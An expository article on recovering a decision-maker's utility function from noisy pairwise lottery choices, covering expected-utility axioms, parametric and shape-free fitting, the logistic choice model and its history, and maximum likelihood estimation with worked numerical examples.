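# Eliciting a hidden utility function from noisy pairwise comparisons without assuming its form

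## What a utility function is and what comparisons can show about it

Utility elicitation is the part of decision theory that deals with measuring how much a person values different outcomes. In each of a series of queries, a decision-maker chooses between two options. An analyst uses the answers to reconstruct the decision-maker's utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the decision-maker likes better. The function is hidden in the sense that nobody can look it up and most people could not write down their own. Financial advisers want such functions for choosing portfolios, and market researchers want them for designing products. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, also mention recommendation systems and the reward functions of large language models.

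The reconstruction is hard because the analyst usually does not know what kind of curve to expect, and because people do not always give the same answer to the same query.

### Ranking outcomes and measuring the gaps between them

Suppose a decision-maker's utilities for payoffs of 0, 50, 75 and 100 are 0, 0.3, 0.8 and 1, perhaps because a bill of about 70 is due tomorrow, so 50 is not much use and 75 is nearly as good as 100. An analyst who knows none of this might start by offering a choice between sure payments of 50 and 75, then between 75 and 100. A decision-maker who makes no mistakes always takes the larger sum, so the analyst learns only the order of the payoffs. Utilities of 0, 0.9, 0.95 and 1 would produce the same answers. An *ordinal* utility function gives only a ranking, while a *cardinal* one also gives the relative sizes of the differences, for instance that this decision-maker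 gains more from the step between 50 and 75 (0.5) than from the step between 0 and 50 (0.3).

Choices involving lotteries reveal such differences. A lottery yields stated outcomes with stated probabilities, and its expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of those outcomes. Suppose the analyst offers a choice between a sure 50 and a coin toss that pays 75 or nothing. The toss has an expected utility of 0.4 and the sure 50 has a utility of 0.3, so the decision-maker takes the toss. The toss is better exactly when half of u(75) exceeds u(50), so this single choice shows that utility rises more from 50 to 75 than from 0 to 50.

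The inference works only if the decision-maker ranks lotteries by expected utility rather than by, say, their worst outcome. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard justification for expected utility in the 1940s, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. It rests on four conditions. The decision-maker can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C (transitivity), and some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity). Mixing the same third lottery into A and B in the same proportion does not change which one the decision-maker prefers (independence). Preferences meet all four conditions if and only if they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.

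In the example, continuity implies that some chance of winning 100, and otherwise nothing, is exactly as good to the decision-maker as a sure 50. That chance is 30%, and the equivalent chance for a sure 75 is 80%. Independence implies that, in a lottery that pays 50 or 75 with equal probability, the decision-maker does not mind replacing the 50 with a 30% chance of 100 and the 75 with an 80% chance of 100. The result is a 55% chance of 100. Every lottery can be reduced in this way to an equally good chance of the best payoff. The decision-maker prefers lotteries with a higher equivalent chance, and this chance is the lottery's expected utility.

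The same reasoning explains why utility has no natural zero or unit. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes no choice, because the expected utilities of all lotteries shift or scale together. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way. The analyst has to set two values before the others mean anything, and Chen and Liu follow the usual convention of 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best. After that, u(50) = 0.3 is the factual claim that the decision-maker is indifferent between a sure 50 and a 30% chance of 100. It does not measure happiness and cannot be compared with another person's 0.3.

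Comparisons constrain that number only through inequalities. If the decision-maker rejects a sure 50 for a 40% chance of 100, u(50) is at most 0.4. If they then prefer the sure 50 to a 20% chance, it is at least 0.2. Starting from the full range of 0 to 1, an analyst who halves the interval with each query needs seven correct answers to narrow u(50) to a range less than 0.01 wide. Other lotteries produce inequalities that involve several utilities at once, as the coin toss did with u(50) and u(75).

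All of this assumes that people maximize expected utility, which experiments give some reason to doubt. Gu, Bhattacharjya and Subramanian (2018), in *Nonparametric estimation of utility functions*, cite evidence that people tend to overweight low probabilities and underweight high ones. If a 10% chance of the best outcome feels like 20% to someone, they will accept it in exchange for a payoff with a utility of 0.2, and the analyst will record that utility as 0.1. Chen and Liu still assume expected utility. Without some rule for combining probabilities with utilities, choices between lotteries would reveal nothing about u.

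### How much to assume about the curve

Long questionnaires tire decision-makers and make their answers less reliable, which is why Gu and colleagues call the small number of queries a fundamental challenge. An analyst who must draw a whole curve from a couple of dozen answers will understandably want to assume something about the curve in advance.

The most drastic assumption is a *parametric family*, a set of functions in which a few numbers determine the whole curve. According to Gu and colleagues, the most common families are the exponential and the power functions:

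exponential: u(x) = a − b · sgn(ρ) · exp(−x/ρ)

power: u(x) = a + b · sgn(α) · sgn(x) · |x|^α

Here b is positive and sgn is the sign of a number, +1 or −1. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1 fixes a and b. The exponential becomes (1 − exp(−x/ρ)) / (1 − exp(−100/ρ)), and the power function, for positive α, becomes (x/100)^α. One number then describes the person's whole attitude to risk, so these families need very few queries. They also make strong assumptions about the person. An exponential utility implies that adding the same sum to every payoff in a query never changes the choice. A power utility implies the same for multiplying every payoff by the same factor. The only other functions with these properties are the straight line and the logarithm, which are limiting cases of the two families. A person with a bill to pay has no reason to satisfy either condition, since they judge a gamble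 over amounts just below the bill quite differently from one over amounts well above it.

A *shape restriction* is a milder assumption, which requires the utility to have a general property without specifying a formula. Requiring the utility to be increasing means assuming that the person prefers more money to less. Requiring it to be concave, so that each further unit adds no more than the one before, means assuming that the person is risk-averse and never prefers a lottery to receiving its average payoff for certain. An S-shaped utility is convex up to some inflection point and concave beyond it, and describes someone who seeks risk among low payoffs and avoids it among high ones. A bound on the slope, called Lipschitz continuity, prevents a little more money from making an enormous difference to utility. The analyst has to supply the bound L, which Chen and Liu interpret as the most that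 the decision-maker would pay for a marginal unit of the outcome when they have nothing.

A *non-parametric* method assumes no particular family of functions, but it may still assume a shape. Chen and Liu's method, for example, is non-parametric but requires the utility function to be increasing and concave, with a bounded slope. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does not require concavity, a bounded slope or any knowledge of inflection points, but it still assumes that utility never falls as the payoff rises. That assumption is very weak for money, but it would be a serious one for something like room temperature, which can be too high.

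Restricting the shape of the utility function helps when the restriction is true. In Chen and Liu's simulations, the decision-maker's utility was increasing and concave, and estimates that used these facts approached the true utility with fewer queries than estimates that did not. But it is hard to know beforehand whether a restriction is true. Chen and Liu defend concavity on theoretical grounds, because it describes the risk-averse decision-maker of standard economics. Zhang and colleagues are more doubtful. They argue that reliable information about shape is often missing in practice, and that even where researchers have reported a pattern, such as utility that is concave, then convex, then concave again, the locations of the inflection points are typically unknown. Requiring this information beforehand is also somewhat circular. A tendency in the population does not establish whether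 a particular person seeks or avoids risk, or over which payoffs, and the queries are largely meant to find that out.

### What a wrong assumption costs

Suppose the analyst has correctly learned that u(50) = 0.3 and fits an exponential curve. At 50, the exponential formula simplifies to 1/(1 + q), where q = exp(−50/ρ). Setting this to 0.3 gives q = 7/3 and ρ of about −59, so the curve is convex. At 75, the formula becomes (q^1.5 − 1)/(q² − 1), or about 0.58, but the decision-maker's actual utility for 75 is 0.8. The decision-maker therefore prefers a sure 75 to a 70% chance of 100, while the fitted curve predicts the opposite choice because 0.58 is less than 0.7.

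The exponential formula fails here because its curve bends the same way along its whole length. A value of 0.3 at the halfway point forces the curve to be convex, so between 50 and 100 it can't rise above the straight line from 0.3 to 1, which passes through 0.65 at 75. A power function fails for the same reason and gives 0.61 at 75.

More data do not fix the poor fit. An exponential curve through the correct value at 75 is far too high at 50. The curve with the smallest total squared error at the two payoffs misses both by more than 0.1, and it gets both queries in the following table wrong.

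| Utility curve | u(50) | u(75) | Sure 50 or 40% chance of 100 | Sure 75 or 70% chance of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker's own | 0.30 | 0.80 | lottery | sure 75 |
| Exponential, matched at 50 | 0.30 | 0.58 | lottery | lottery (wrong) |
| Exponential, matched at 75 | 0.57 | 0.80 | sure 50 (wrong) | sure 75 |
| Exponential, least squares | 0.41 | 0.675 | sure 50 (wrong) | lottery (wrong) |
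| Power, matched at 50 | 0.30 | 0.61 | lottery | lottery (wrong) |
| Concave, least squares | 0.50 | 0.75 | sure 50 (wrong) | sure 75 |

Gu and colleagues point out that a parametric method reproduces the utilities the analyst measured only if the person's utility function belongs to the family the method assumes.

A wrong shape restriction also distorts the estimate, as the last row of the table shows. A concave curve from 0 to 1 never falls below the straight line between its ends, so concavity forces u(50) to be at least 0.5, however many answers indicate 0.3. The closest concave curve for this decision-maker is the straight line itself, so the analyst would conclude that a person with strong and changeable attitudes to risk does not care about risk at all.

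Vaguer restrictions can fail if their details are wrong. The example is S-shaped, with its steepest stretch between 50 and 75. If an analyst assumed an S-shape but put the inflection point at 25, the curve would have to climb at least as steeply between 25 and 50 as between 50 and 75. That would require u(25) to be −0.2 or lower, which is impossible for an increasing utility function that starts at 0. Given u(50) = 0.3, even a slope limit of 0.015 per unit of money, 50% above the average slope of 0.01, would confine u(75) to values between 0.625 and 0.675.

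### How often people contradict themselves

So far the decision-maker has made no mistakes. Gu and colleagues call an assessment noise-free when the decision-maker answers every query consistently with a single utility function, and noisy otherwise. "Error-free" elicitation means the same as noise-free. The *response error* is the random part of an answer, which can make the answer disagree with the underlying utility. If the decision-maker in the example had mistakenly taken the sure 50 over the 40% chance of 100, an analyst who trusted every answer would have concluded that u(50) was at least 0.4, and no later query inside that range could have recovered the true value of 0.3. Some interactive methods do trust every answer.

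Chen and Liu put the consistency of risky choices at about 75–85% on average, citing Hey (2001), *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*. The best description of how such figures are measured is in Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, who based one of their experiments on Hey's gambles. Hey had people make the same set of choices five times, in a new random order each time. Each gamble had three outcomes from a pool of four sums of money, with probabilities in eighths that Hey displayed as segmented circles. Consistency was how often a person chose the same gamble from the same pair in one round and the next. On that measure, Spicer and colleagues report a mean of 89.8% for Hey's experiment, which is above the range Chen and Liu give.

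The 75–85% range fits later experiments much better. In their first experiment, Spicer and colleagues showed people 50 pairs of gambles four times each, without feedback on outcomes, and paid out on one randomly chosen trial to encourage careful choices. They dropped participants who failed to pick the plainly better gamble in three test pairs, then set those pairs aside, which left 155 people and 47 pairs. When they compared each of the four rounds with every other, choices agreed 80.7% of the time. In a second experiment, 28 people answered 72 more varied pairs twelve times over three sessions in a week, and agreement was 76.0%. Spicer and colleagues also cite 79% from an earlier study by Glöckner and Pachur that used some of the same pairs. The 75–85% range is therefore a reasonable summary of this literature, but attributing it to Hey is doubtful. Part of the gap between Hey's results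 and the later ones probably comes from how agreement was counted, because Hey compared only adjacent rounds and Spicer and colleagues found that agreement falls as repetitions lie further apart.

The disagreement rate implied by these figures is higher than the error rate, because one mistaken answer is enough to make a pair disagree. Random answers would still agree half the time, so 50% is the floor. If someone picks the option they really prefer with probability q on each occasion, independently, the two answers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If all queries are equally hard, agreement of 80.7% corresponds to a q of about 0.89, so roughly one answer in nine would go against the person's own preference. If difficulty varies, the average q is somewhat lower.

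That calculation assumes a fixed preference with errors around it, which the experiments only partly support. To test whether the order of the questions caused the contradictions, Spicer and colleagues repeated some rounds in the same order and others in a different one. The order made no difference, which suggests that the noise is inside the person. In the first experiment, agreement was also higher when the two gambles differed more in expected value, as one would expect if errors mostly affect close calls. But people became more consistent with practice without moving reliably closer to expected utility. They moved away from expected value and towards a simple rule of avoiding the gamble with the larger chance of the lowest outcome, so some of the change from round to round was a change in how they chose.

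Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) report a more encouraging result in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*. They showed 308 people 15 menus of lotteries five times each and let them put off choosing at a cost. More of them behaved as utility maximisers in the last round than in the first. Indifference, which the title mentions, is another explanation for changed answers, because someone who likes two lotteries equally can take one today and the other tomorrow without making an error.

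People also differ a good deal in how noisy their answers are. In Hey's experiment the noise faded with repetition for some participants and stayed high for others, so an analyst cannot use the same error rate for everyone. Chen and Liu estimate the amount of noise for each decision-maker along with the utility function. Their logistic model turns the difference in utility between two options into a probability of choosing each. A single number in the model, the noise scale σ, sets how random the answers are. For the decision-maker with the bill to pay, σ is 0.2 whenever the answers are noisy.

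## The logistic model of inconsistent answers

In the logistic model, a decision-maker has fixed utilities, but each option in a query seems a little better or worse than it really is. The decision-maker picks the one that seems better at that moment. Chen and Liu attribute the distortion to limited attention, changes of mood and misperception of the query. An analyst can't observe any of these, so Chen and Liu represent their combined effect by a random number.

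### From random errors to a choice probability

U(A) denotes the utility of option A, or its expected utility if A is a lottery. In a query between A and B, the decision-maker compares U(A) + ε_A with U(B) + ε_B and chooses the option with the larger total. The errors ε_A and ε_B are drawn independently from the same distribution, and they are redrawn for every query, so the answer can change when a query is repeated. A lottery gets a single error, added to its expected utility, however many outcomes it has.

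Following common practice, Chen and Liu draw the errors from a Gumbel distribution with location 0 and scale σ. The probability that such an error is at most x is

F(x) = exp(−exp(−x/σ))

The Gumbel distribution looks like a lopsided bell curve, with its peak at zero and a longer tail on the right. Its standard deviation is about 1.28σ, so σ sets the typical size of the errors. Its mean is about 0.58σ rather than zero, but this doesn't affect the choice because it adds the same amount to both options on average.

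Let d = U(A) − U(B). The decision-maker chooses A if ε_B is at most ε_A + d. If ε_A happens to equal x, the probability of this is F(x + d). Substituting t = exp(−x/σ) turns it into exp(−t·exp(−d/σ)), and t has the exponential density exp(−t) because ε_A has a Gumbel distribution. Averaging over t gives

P(A over B) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t·exp(−d/σ)) · exp(−t) dt = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/σ))

since the integral of exp(−kt) from zero to infinity is 1/k. The result is the logistic function of d/σ, an S-shaped curve that passes through one half when the two utilities are equal. An equivalent form is exp(U(A)/σ) / [exp(U(A)/σ) + exp(U(B)/σ)].

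*The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) proves the result in a way that suggests a picture in which each option has an alarm clock with a random, memoryless waiting time, and the decision-maker takes the option whose clock rings first. If each option's clock rings at an average rate of exp(U/σ), the probability that A's clock rings first is A's rate divided by the sum of the two rates, which is the formula above.

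The decision-maker with the bill to pay has a σ of 0.2. A sure 50 has a utility of 0.3, and a 40% chance of 100 has an expected utility of 0.4. The gap of 0.1 is half of σ, so the decision-maker takes the lottery 62% of the time and wrongly takes the sure 50 the other 38%. The choice between a sure 50 and a coin toss for 75 has the same gap, so it has the same error rate. With a gap of 0.5, the decision-maker picks the better option 92% of the time.

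The decision-maker would take the 40% chance of 100 over the sure 50 in 99.3% of cases if σ were 0.02, and in 51% if σ were 2. As σ approaches zero, the decision-maker chooses the better option every time, however small its advantage. As σ grows without limit, every answer becomes a coin flip, and the analyst learns nothing about utility from it. Chen and Liu exclude the error-free extreme by assuming that σ lies above some fixed positive minimum, so that neither answer has probability zero.

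Experiments give a rough idea of realistic values. If all the queries in Spicer and colleagues' first experiment were equally hard, the results imply an error rate of roughly one in nine, which corresponds to a utility gap of about 2.1σ on the logistic curve.

### Where the model came from

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that one person judges the same pair of items, such as two weights or two shades of grey, differently on different occasions. He concluded that the impression an item makes on the observer fluctuates, and turned this into a method of measurement. Two samples of handwriting are far apart on an observer's scale if the observer nearly always finds the same one better, and at the same point if the verdicts split evenly.

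Thurstone converted proportions to distances by spacing the scale so that the impressions of each item form a normal distribution. In Case V, the simplest version, every item's impressions vary by the same amount. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for utility. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone pointed out that the method needs no objective standard of correctness, because its data are only proportions of similar judgments. It can therefore measure values with no physical counterpart, such as preferences.

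Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a simpler formula in 1952. They gave each item a positive score and set the probability that A beats B to A's score divided by the sum of the two scores. Ernst Zermelo had used the same idea for tournaments in the 1920s. VSNi, which publishes the statistics program GenStat, calls the scores "abilities" in its documentation and takes their logarithms to get the logistic form. Setting each score to exp(U/σ) gives the formula derived above.

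In 1959, the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula from an axiom about observable choice frequencies, without mentioning errors. Luce's choice axiom implies that adding options to a menu doesn't change the ratio between a person's chances of picking A and of picking B. If the axiom holds, every option has a positive score, and the chance of picking it from any menu is its share of the menu's total score. Yellott recounts that Luce noticed these predictions were close to Thurstone's for pairs, and asked what kind of error would make the two theories agree exactly. Adams and Messick had shown in 1957 that, for pairs, the difference between the two errors must follow a logistic distribution. Holman and Marley later found that Gumbel errors produce such a difference and reproduce Luce's formula for menus of any size.

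Yellott then proved that, for pairs, error distributions other than the Gumbel can also produce logistic differences. The Gumbel is the only possibility if the person also chooses from sets of three. An analyst who asks only pairwise queries therefore needs to assume the logistic curve but not Gumbel errors.

Yellott also gives a reason why Gumbel errors might be natural. Suppose someone chooses between a coffee, a tea and a glass of milk, and later chooses from a tray with ten identical copies of each. The chance of choosing coffee should presumably be the same both times. If the errors are independent, only Gumbel errors guarantee this for every set of options. The most tempting of the ten coffees has the largest of ten Gumbel errors, which is itself a Gumbel error shifted up by σ·ln 10. Tea and milk get the same shift, so the chance of choosing each drink stays the same.

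Daniel McFadden's 1974 work made utility depend on measured attributes of the options, which gave economists a version of the model they could fit to data on real decisions, such as how people travel to work. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) surveys this work and credits Jacob Marschak and H. D. Block with first bringing Thurstone's and Luce's results into economics. McFadden's own theorem is close to Yellott's. Independent and identically distributed errors yield Luce's formula if and only if they follow a Gumbel distribution, which McFadden calls "Weibull".

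McFadden also noted that one person who draws a new utility function for each choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but different utilities. This was useful to economists, who usually see one choice from each of many people. But it means σ measures one person's inconsistency only if all the answers come from that person. If answers from several people are pooled, σ also reflects disagreement between them.

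The best-known objection to Luce's formula concerns menus of more than two options. McFadden imagines people who are indifferent on average between a pony and a bicycle, and who are then also offered a second bicycle in another colour. Common sense suggests that half of them would still pick the pony, but Luce's formula gives each option a probability of one third. Pairwise queries avoid this problem because each query offers only two options.

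The formula is now very common. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm note in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that every logistic regression on choice data implicitly assumes it, and that neuroscientists and cognitive psychologists use it under the name "softmax". Chen and Liu's contribution is to put expected utilities into the formula without assuming that the utility function belongs to a parametric family.

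### Logistic or normal errors

Statisticians call the version with Thurstone's normal errors the *probit* model. It differs from the logistic model only in its *link function*, which turns a utility difference d into a choice probability. If the difference between the two errors is normal with standard deviation τ, the probability of choosing A is Φ(d/τ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Φ has no simple closed form, which is one reason the logistic version is more convenient.

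With τ set to about 1.7σ, the two curves never differ by more than one percentage point. Rodríguez likewise says that models with independent normal errors give very similar results to logit models once both are on the same scale. Analysts rarely have enough answers from one person to tell the curves apart.

The relative difference between the two curves is larger for very unlikely mistakes. When the decision-maker with σ = 0.2 chooses between the worst outcome and the best, a utility gap of 1, the logistic curve implies a wrong answer about once in 150 queries, and the matched normal curve about once in 600. Chen and Liu consider the Gumbel's heavier tails an advantage because they allow for more aberrant answers. The logistic model assigns a higher probability to a careless answer to an easy query, so a single such answer distorts the estimated utilities less.

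### How answer frequencies reveal the size of a preference

The odds of choosing A are the probability of A divided by the probability of B. In the logistic model they equal exp(d/σ), so taking the natural logarithm gives

log-odds of A over B = (U(A) − U(B)) / σ

The logarithm of the odds therefore equals the utility difference in units of σ. Someone who chooses A over B 73% of the time has odds of about 2.7 to 1 and log-odds of 1, so A's utility is higher by one σ. A frequency of 88% means a gap of 2σ, and 95% means 3σ.

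This makes it possible to measure cardinal utility without lotteries. For example, utilities of 0, 0.3, 0.8 and 1 produce the same error-free choices between sure payoffs as utilities of 0, 0.9, 0.95 and 1, but very different choice frequencies when σ is 0.2.

| Query between sure payoffs | Better payoff chosen, utilities 0, 0.3, 0.8, 1 | Log-odds | Better payoff chosen, utilities 0, 0.9, 0.95, 1 | Log-odds |
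|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or 0 | 82% | 1.5 | 99% | 4.5 |
| 75 or 50 | 92% | 2.5 | 56% | 0.25 |
| 100 or 75 | 73% | 1.0 | 56% | 0.25 |

An analyst who knew the first person's frequencies could calculate the utilities from them. The three log-odds add up to 5, the distance from the worst payoff to the best. The step from 0 to 50 accounts for 1.5 of this, or 30%, so u(50) is 0.3. The first two steps together account for 80%, so u(75) is 0.8.

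These frequencies are hard to believe for cash, because hardly anyone would choose 75 over 100 a quarter of the time. The logistic model doesn't account for how obvious a comparison is. The frequencies are more plausible for outcomes with no visible order, such as four flats with the same utilities as the cash amounts.

The information in the answers therefore depends on the errors as well as the options. Error-free choices between sure outcomes reveal only a ranking, but error-free choices between lotteries reveal cardinal utility, because the stated probabilities provide a scale for measuring utility differences. When answers follow the logistic model, the errors provide such a scale even for sure outcomes, so a decision-maker who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more when comparing sure outcomes than one who never does.

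With lotteries, the analyst assumes that people maximize expected utility, and with sure outcomes, that choice frequencies follow a particular link function. Converting the first person's frequencies in the table with a normal curve instead of a logistic one would give u(50) = 0.31 and u(75) = 0.79, so the choice between these two curves hardly matters. A link function with a very different shape could change the utilities much more.

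The two measures of utility need not agree. A person could reliably tell two good flats apart and still be unwilling to take any risk to get the better one. Chen and Liu's model uses a single function u for both, which gives a testable prediction. If choices among sure outcomes put u(50) at 0.3, the decision-maker should split evenly between a sure 50 and a 30% chance of 100. An even split is also more robust evidence than a frequency of 73% or 92%, because options of equal utility are each chosen half the time whenever the two errors are independent and have the same distribution. The analyst can therefore infer u(50) = 0.3 from an even split without knowing the shape of that distribution.

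### Separating utility from noise

Choice probabilities depend on U and σ only through the ratio U/σ, the *scaled utility*. Multiplying all the utilities and σ by the same positive number leaves every probability unchanged, so utilities of 0, 0.3, 0.8 and 1 with σ = 0.2 fit the answers exactly as well as utilities of 0, 1.5, 4 and 5 with σ = 1. Chen and Liu note that choices alone can't identify u and σ separately.

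By convention, the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, so the scaled utility runs from 0 to 1/σ and its highest value determines σ. In the example that value is 5, so σ is 0.2, and dividing all the scaled utilities by 5 gives u. Many models of product choice instead set σ to 1 and leave the range of utilities free. Chen and Liu prefer to keep σ as a separate number because it has a natural interpretation and because dividing by σ may not work for other kinds of data, such as ratings.

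The value of σ depends on which outcomes the analyst chose as endpoints. If 75 were the best outcome, the same decision-maker, with unchanged behaviour, would have a u(50) of 0.375 and a σ of 0.25. Comparing people by their σ is also risky. Someone with a σ of 0.4 might be twice as careless as someone with a σ of 0.2, or might care half as much about getting the best outcome rather than the worst, and both would produce the same answers. Chen and Liu interpret a small σ as a sign of "greater emotional stability", but choices alone do not support that interpretation.

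### How odds multiply along a chain

Utility differences add up. The gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Since log-odds are proportional to utility gaps, they add up too, and the odds themselves multiply:

odds of A over C = (odds of A over B) × (odds of B over C)

Let A, B and C be payoffs of 100, 75 and 50 for the decision-maker in the example, who chooses A over B 73% of the time (odds of about 2.7) and B over C 92% of the time (odds of about 12.2). Under the logistic model, the odds of choosing A over C are the product of these, about 33, so the decision-maker should choose A over C about 97% of the time. The analyst can calculate this without knowing u or σ, and can test it by repeating the query between A and C enough times.

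Longer lists give more such tests. Four outcomes form six pairs, but the logistic model has only three free parameters, u(50), u(75) and σ. The frequencies for three pairs that connect all the outcomes determine these parameters, which then determine the frequencies for the other three pairs.

Other link functions give different rules for the third pair. In the probit model, the normal deviates Φ⁻¹(P) add instead of the log-odds. Yellott also discusses a model by Dawkins in which each option has a threshold and a random level of excitation determines which thresholds a person crosses. For pairs, this model is equivalent to a link function based on the Laplace distribution, and its rule multiplies the probabilities of the two less likely answers.

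| Model | Rule for A over C, when A is better than B and B better than C | Prediction from 73.1% and 92.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | odds multiply | 97.1% |
| Normal (probit) | Φ⁻¹(P) adds up | 98.0% |
| Dawkins | 1 − 2 × P(B over A) × P(C over B) | 95.9% |

An analyst would need to repeat the query between A and C about 1,400 times to distinguish the logistic prediction from the normal one with reasonable confidence, even if they already knew the other two frequencies exactly. Yellott reports that Dawkins's own paired-comparison data fit all three models very well. A chain of three options can therefore reveal a large departure from the logistic model, such as A beating C only 80% of the time, but it is poor at distinguishing similar curves.

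### Which inconsistencies fit the model

A decision-maker who follows the logistic model regularly contradicts themselves. If they choose between 100 and 75 twice, they give different answers 39% of the time. For 75 and 50, where the utility gap is larger, they do so 14% of the time. Reversals are most common when the options have similar utility and become rare as the gap grows.

Cycles can also occur, in which the decision-maker picks A over B, B over C and then C over A, because the errors change from query to query. If each option kept the same error throughout the interview, all the answers would fit a single ranking. In the example, the probability of this cycle is 0.73 × 0.92 × 0.03, or about 2%. It follows from the multiplication rule that the opposite cycle, in which B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, is equally likely for any three options. Cycles are most frequent when all three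 options are equally good, making up a quarter of all sets of three answers.

The model does not allow systematic cycles. If a person picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each more than half the time, A would need a higher utility than B, B a higher utility than C, and C a higher utility than A, which is impossible. Raising σ does not help, since more noise only moves every frequency closer to one half. The model also rules out cycles in one direction being reliably more common than cycles in the other, even if no majority preference is cyclic, because the odds would then not multiply as the model requires.

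The logistic model also requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C more often than A beats B and more often than B beats C. If a person picks flat A over flat B 90% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, but A over C only 60% of the time, the model cannot describe their preferences. Chance alone would be unlikely to explain these figures if each came from a hundred answers.

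Finally, fixed utilities and a fixed σ imply that a person's choice frequencies stay the same throughout an interview. But participants in Spicer and colleagues' experiments became more consistent with practice, so an analyst who repeats queries to estimate those frequencies may be averaging answers from a person whose consistency is changing.

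## Fitting the utility by maximum likelihood without a family or a shape

In practice, an analyst is more likely to have one answer to each of many queries than a precise frequency for each of a few. Maximum likelihood estimation can use such data by finding the utilities and the noise scale that make the observed answers most probable. Chen and Liu apply it to the logistic model.

The paper's main theory assumes an increasing, concave utility with a bounded slope. The shape-free version is a variant described in a remark and tried in one simulation. Its calculation is almost the same as the main version's.

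### The log-likelihood

Suppose the decision-maker has answered K queries, and query k was a choice between options A and B. Let d_k be the expected utility of A minus that of B, and let Z_k be 1 if the decision-maker chose A and −1 if they chose B. In the logistic model, the probability of the answer that the decision-maker actually gave is

1 / (1 + exp(−Z_k · d_k / σ))

The model's errors are independent from one query to the next, so the probability of the whole set of answers is the product of these terms. Its logarithm is a sum, which is easier to work with:

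ℓ(u, σ) = −Σ_k log(1 + exp(−Z_k · d_k / σ))

An answer with probability close to 1 under u adds almost nothing to this sum. An answer with probability one half adds −0.69, and one that contradicts u by a wide margin adds roughly minus the utility gap divided by σ. A smaller σ therefore raises the terms for answers that agree with u and lowers the terms for answers that don't, and the best σ balances the two effects.

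The independence assumption is doubtful when an analyst repeats a query. A decision-maker who remembers an earlier answer and gives it again to be consistent will look less noisy than they are.

### Why a finite list of utilities is enough

The unknown utility function is a whole curve, but the answers depend on it only at certain points. Let y_1 to y_N be the payoffs that appear in at least one query, including the worst and the best. These are the breakpoints. If p_kj is the probability of payoff y_j under option A minus its probability under option B, then

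d_k = Σ_j p_kj · u(y_j)

For instance, in a choice between a sure 50 and a 50% chance of 100, the probability differences are −0.5 for a payoff of 0, 1 for 50 and −0.5 for 100, so d equals u(50) − 0.5 regardless of the utility of 60 or 90.

The likelihood depends on the utility curve only through its values at the breakpoints, so connecting those values with straight lines leaves it unchanged. If the original curve is increasing or concave, or has a slope below some limit, the new curve has the same property. Some piecewise-linear function therefore always maximizes the likelihood, and the analyst only has to estimate N − 2 utilities and σ.

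The straight lines are a convenience, since Chen and Liu show that every admissible function through the same points fits the answers equally well. In the example, a straight line from 0.3 at 50 to 0.8 at 75 gives u(60) = 0.5. But for someone with a bill of about 70 to pay, 60 is probably hardly better than 50, which would put u(60) close to 0.3. If the analyst knows only that utility is increasing, u(60) could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8, and the only way to find out is to ask a query that includes a payoff of 60.

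### How the substitution makes the problem convex

As a function of u and σ, the log-likelihood is awkward to maximize because σ appears in a denominator, and a search could stop at a point that isn't the true maximum. Chen and Liu avoid this by working with the scaled utilities v_j = u(y_j)/σ and with γ = 1/σ. The log-likelihood becomes

ℓ = −Σ_k log(1 + exp(−Z_k · Σ_j p_kj · v_j))

The expression inside each exponential is now linear in the unknowns. Since log(1 + exp(x)) is convex, ℓ is concave in the scaled utilities, and any local maximum is global. Standard convex optimization software finds a maximum efficiently. The analyst then divides by γ to get the utilities and takes 1/γ as the noise scale.

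The shape restrictions also become linear. Let s_j be the slope of the scaled utility between y_j and y_(j+1).

| Assumption | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Utility is 0 at the lowest payoff and 1 at the highest | v_1 = 0 and v_N = γ |
| σ is at least 1/c | 0 ≤ γ ≤ c |
| Utility is increasing | every s_j ≥ 0 |
| Utility is concave | s_(j+1) ≤ s_j for every j |
| The slope of u is at most L | s_1 ≤ Lγ |

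The last constraint limits only the first slope because a concave function is steepest there. Without concavity, the limit would have to apply to each segment separately.

Dropping all three shape restrictions leaves only the first two rows. The model is then essentially an ordinary logistic regression without a constant term, with the probability differences p_kj as explanatory variables and the scaled utilities as coefficients. It can describe preferences about room temperature, where the best outcome lies in the middle, because outcomes between the lowest and the highest can have utilities above 1 or below 0. It still assumes expected utility and logistic errors, and that the decision-maker doesn't prefer the lowest outcome to the highest.

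### Recovering the example from three frequencies

Suppose an analyst asks the decision-maker with the bill each of three queries 100 times. The model has three unknowns, v(50), v(75) and γ, and the data give three frequencies, so the likelihood is highest when the model reproduces the frequencies exactly. The analyst can find the estimate by hand from the log-odds.

| Query | Sure payoff chosen | Equation for the log-odds |
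|---|---|---|
| Sure 50 or 50% chance of 100 | 27 times | v(50) − 0.5γ = −0.995 |
| Sure 75 or 50% chance of 100 | 82 times | v(75) − 0.5γ = 1.516 |
| Sure 75 or 90% chance of 100 | 38 times | v(75) − 0.9γ = −0.490 |

Subtracting the third equation from the second gives 0.4γ = 2.006, so γ is about 5.01 and σ is about 0.20. The second equation then gives v(75) = 4.02, and the first gives v(50) = 1.51. Dividing by γ yields u(75) = 0.80 and u(50) = 0.30, which are the decision-maker's actual utilities. The analyst assumed no formula or shape. The estimated utility is increasing, so requiring it to increase wouldn't have changed the estimate.

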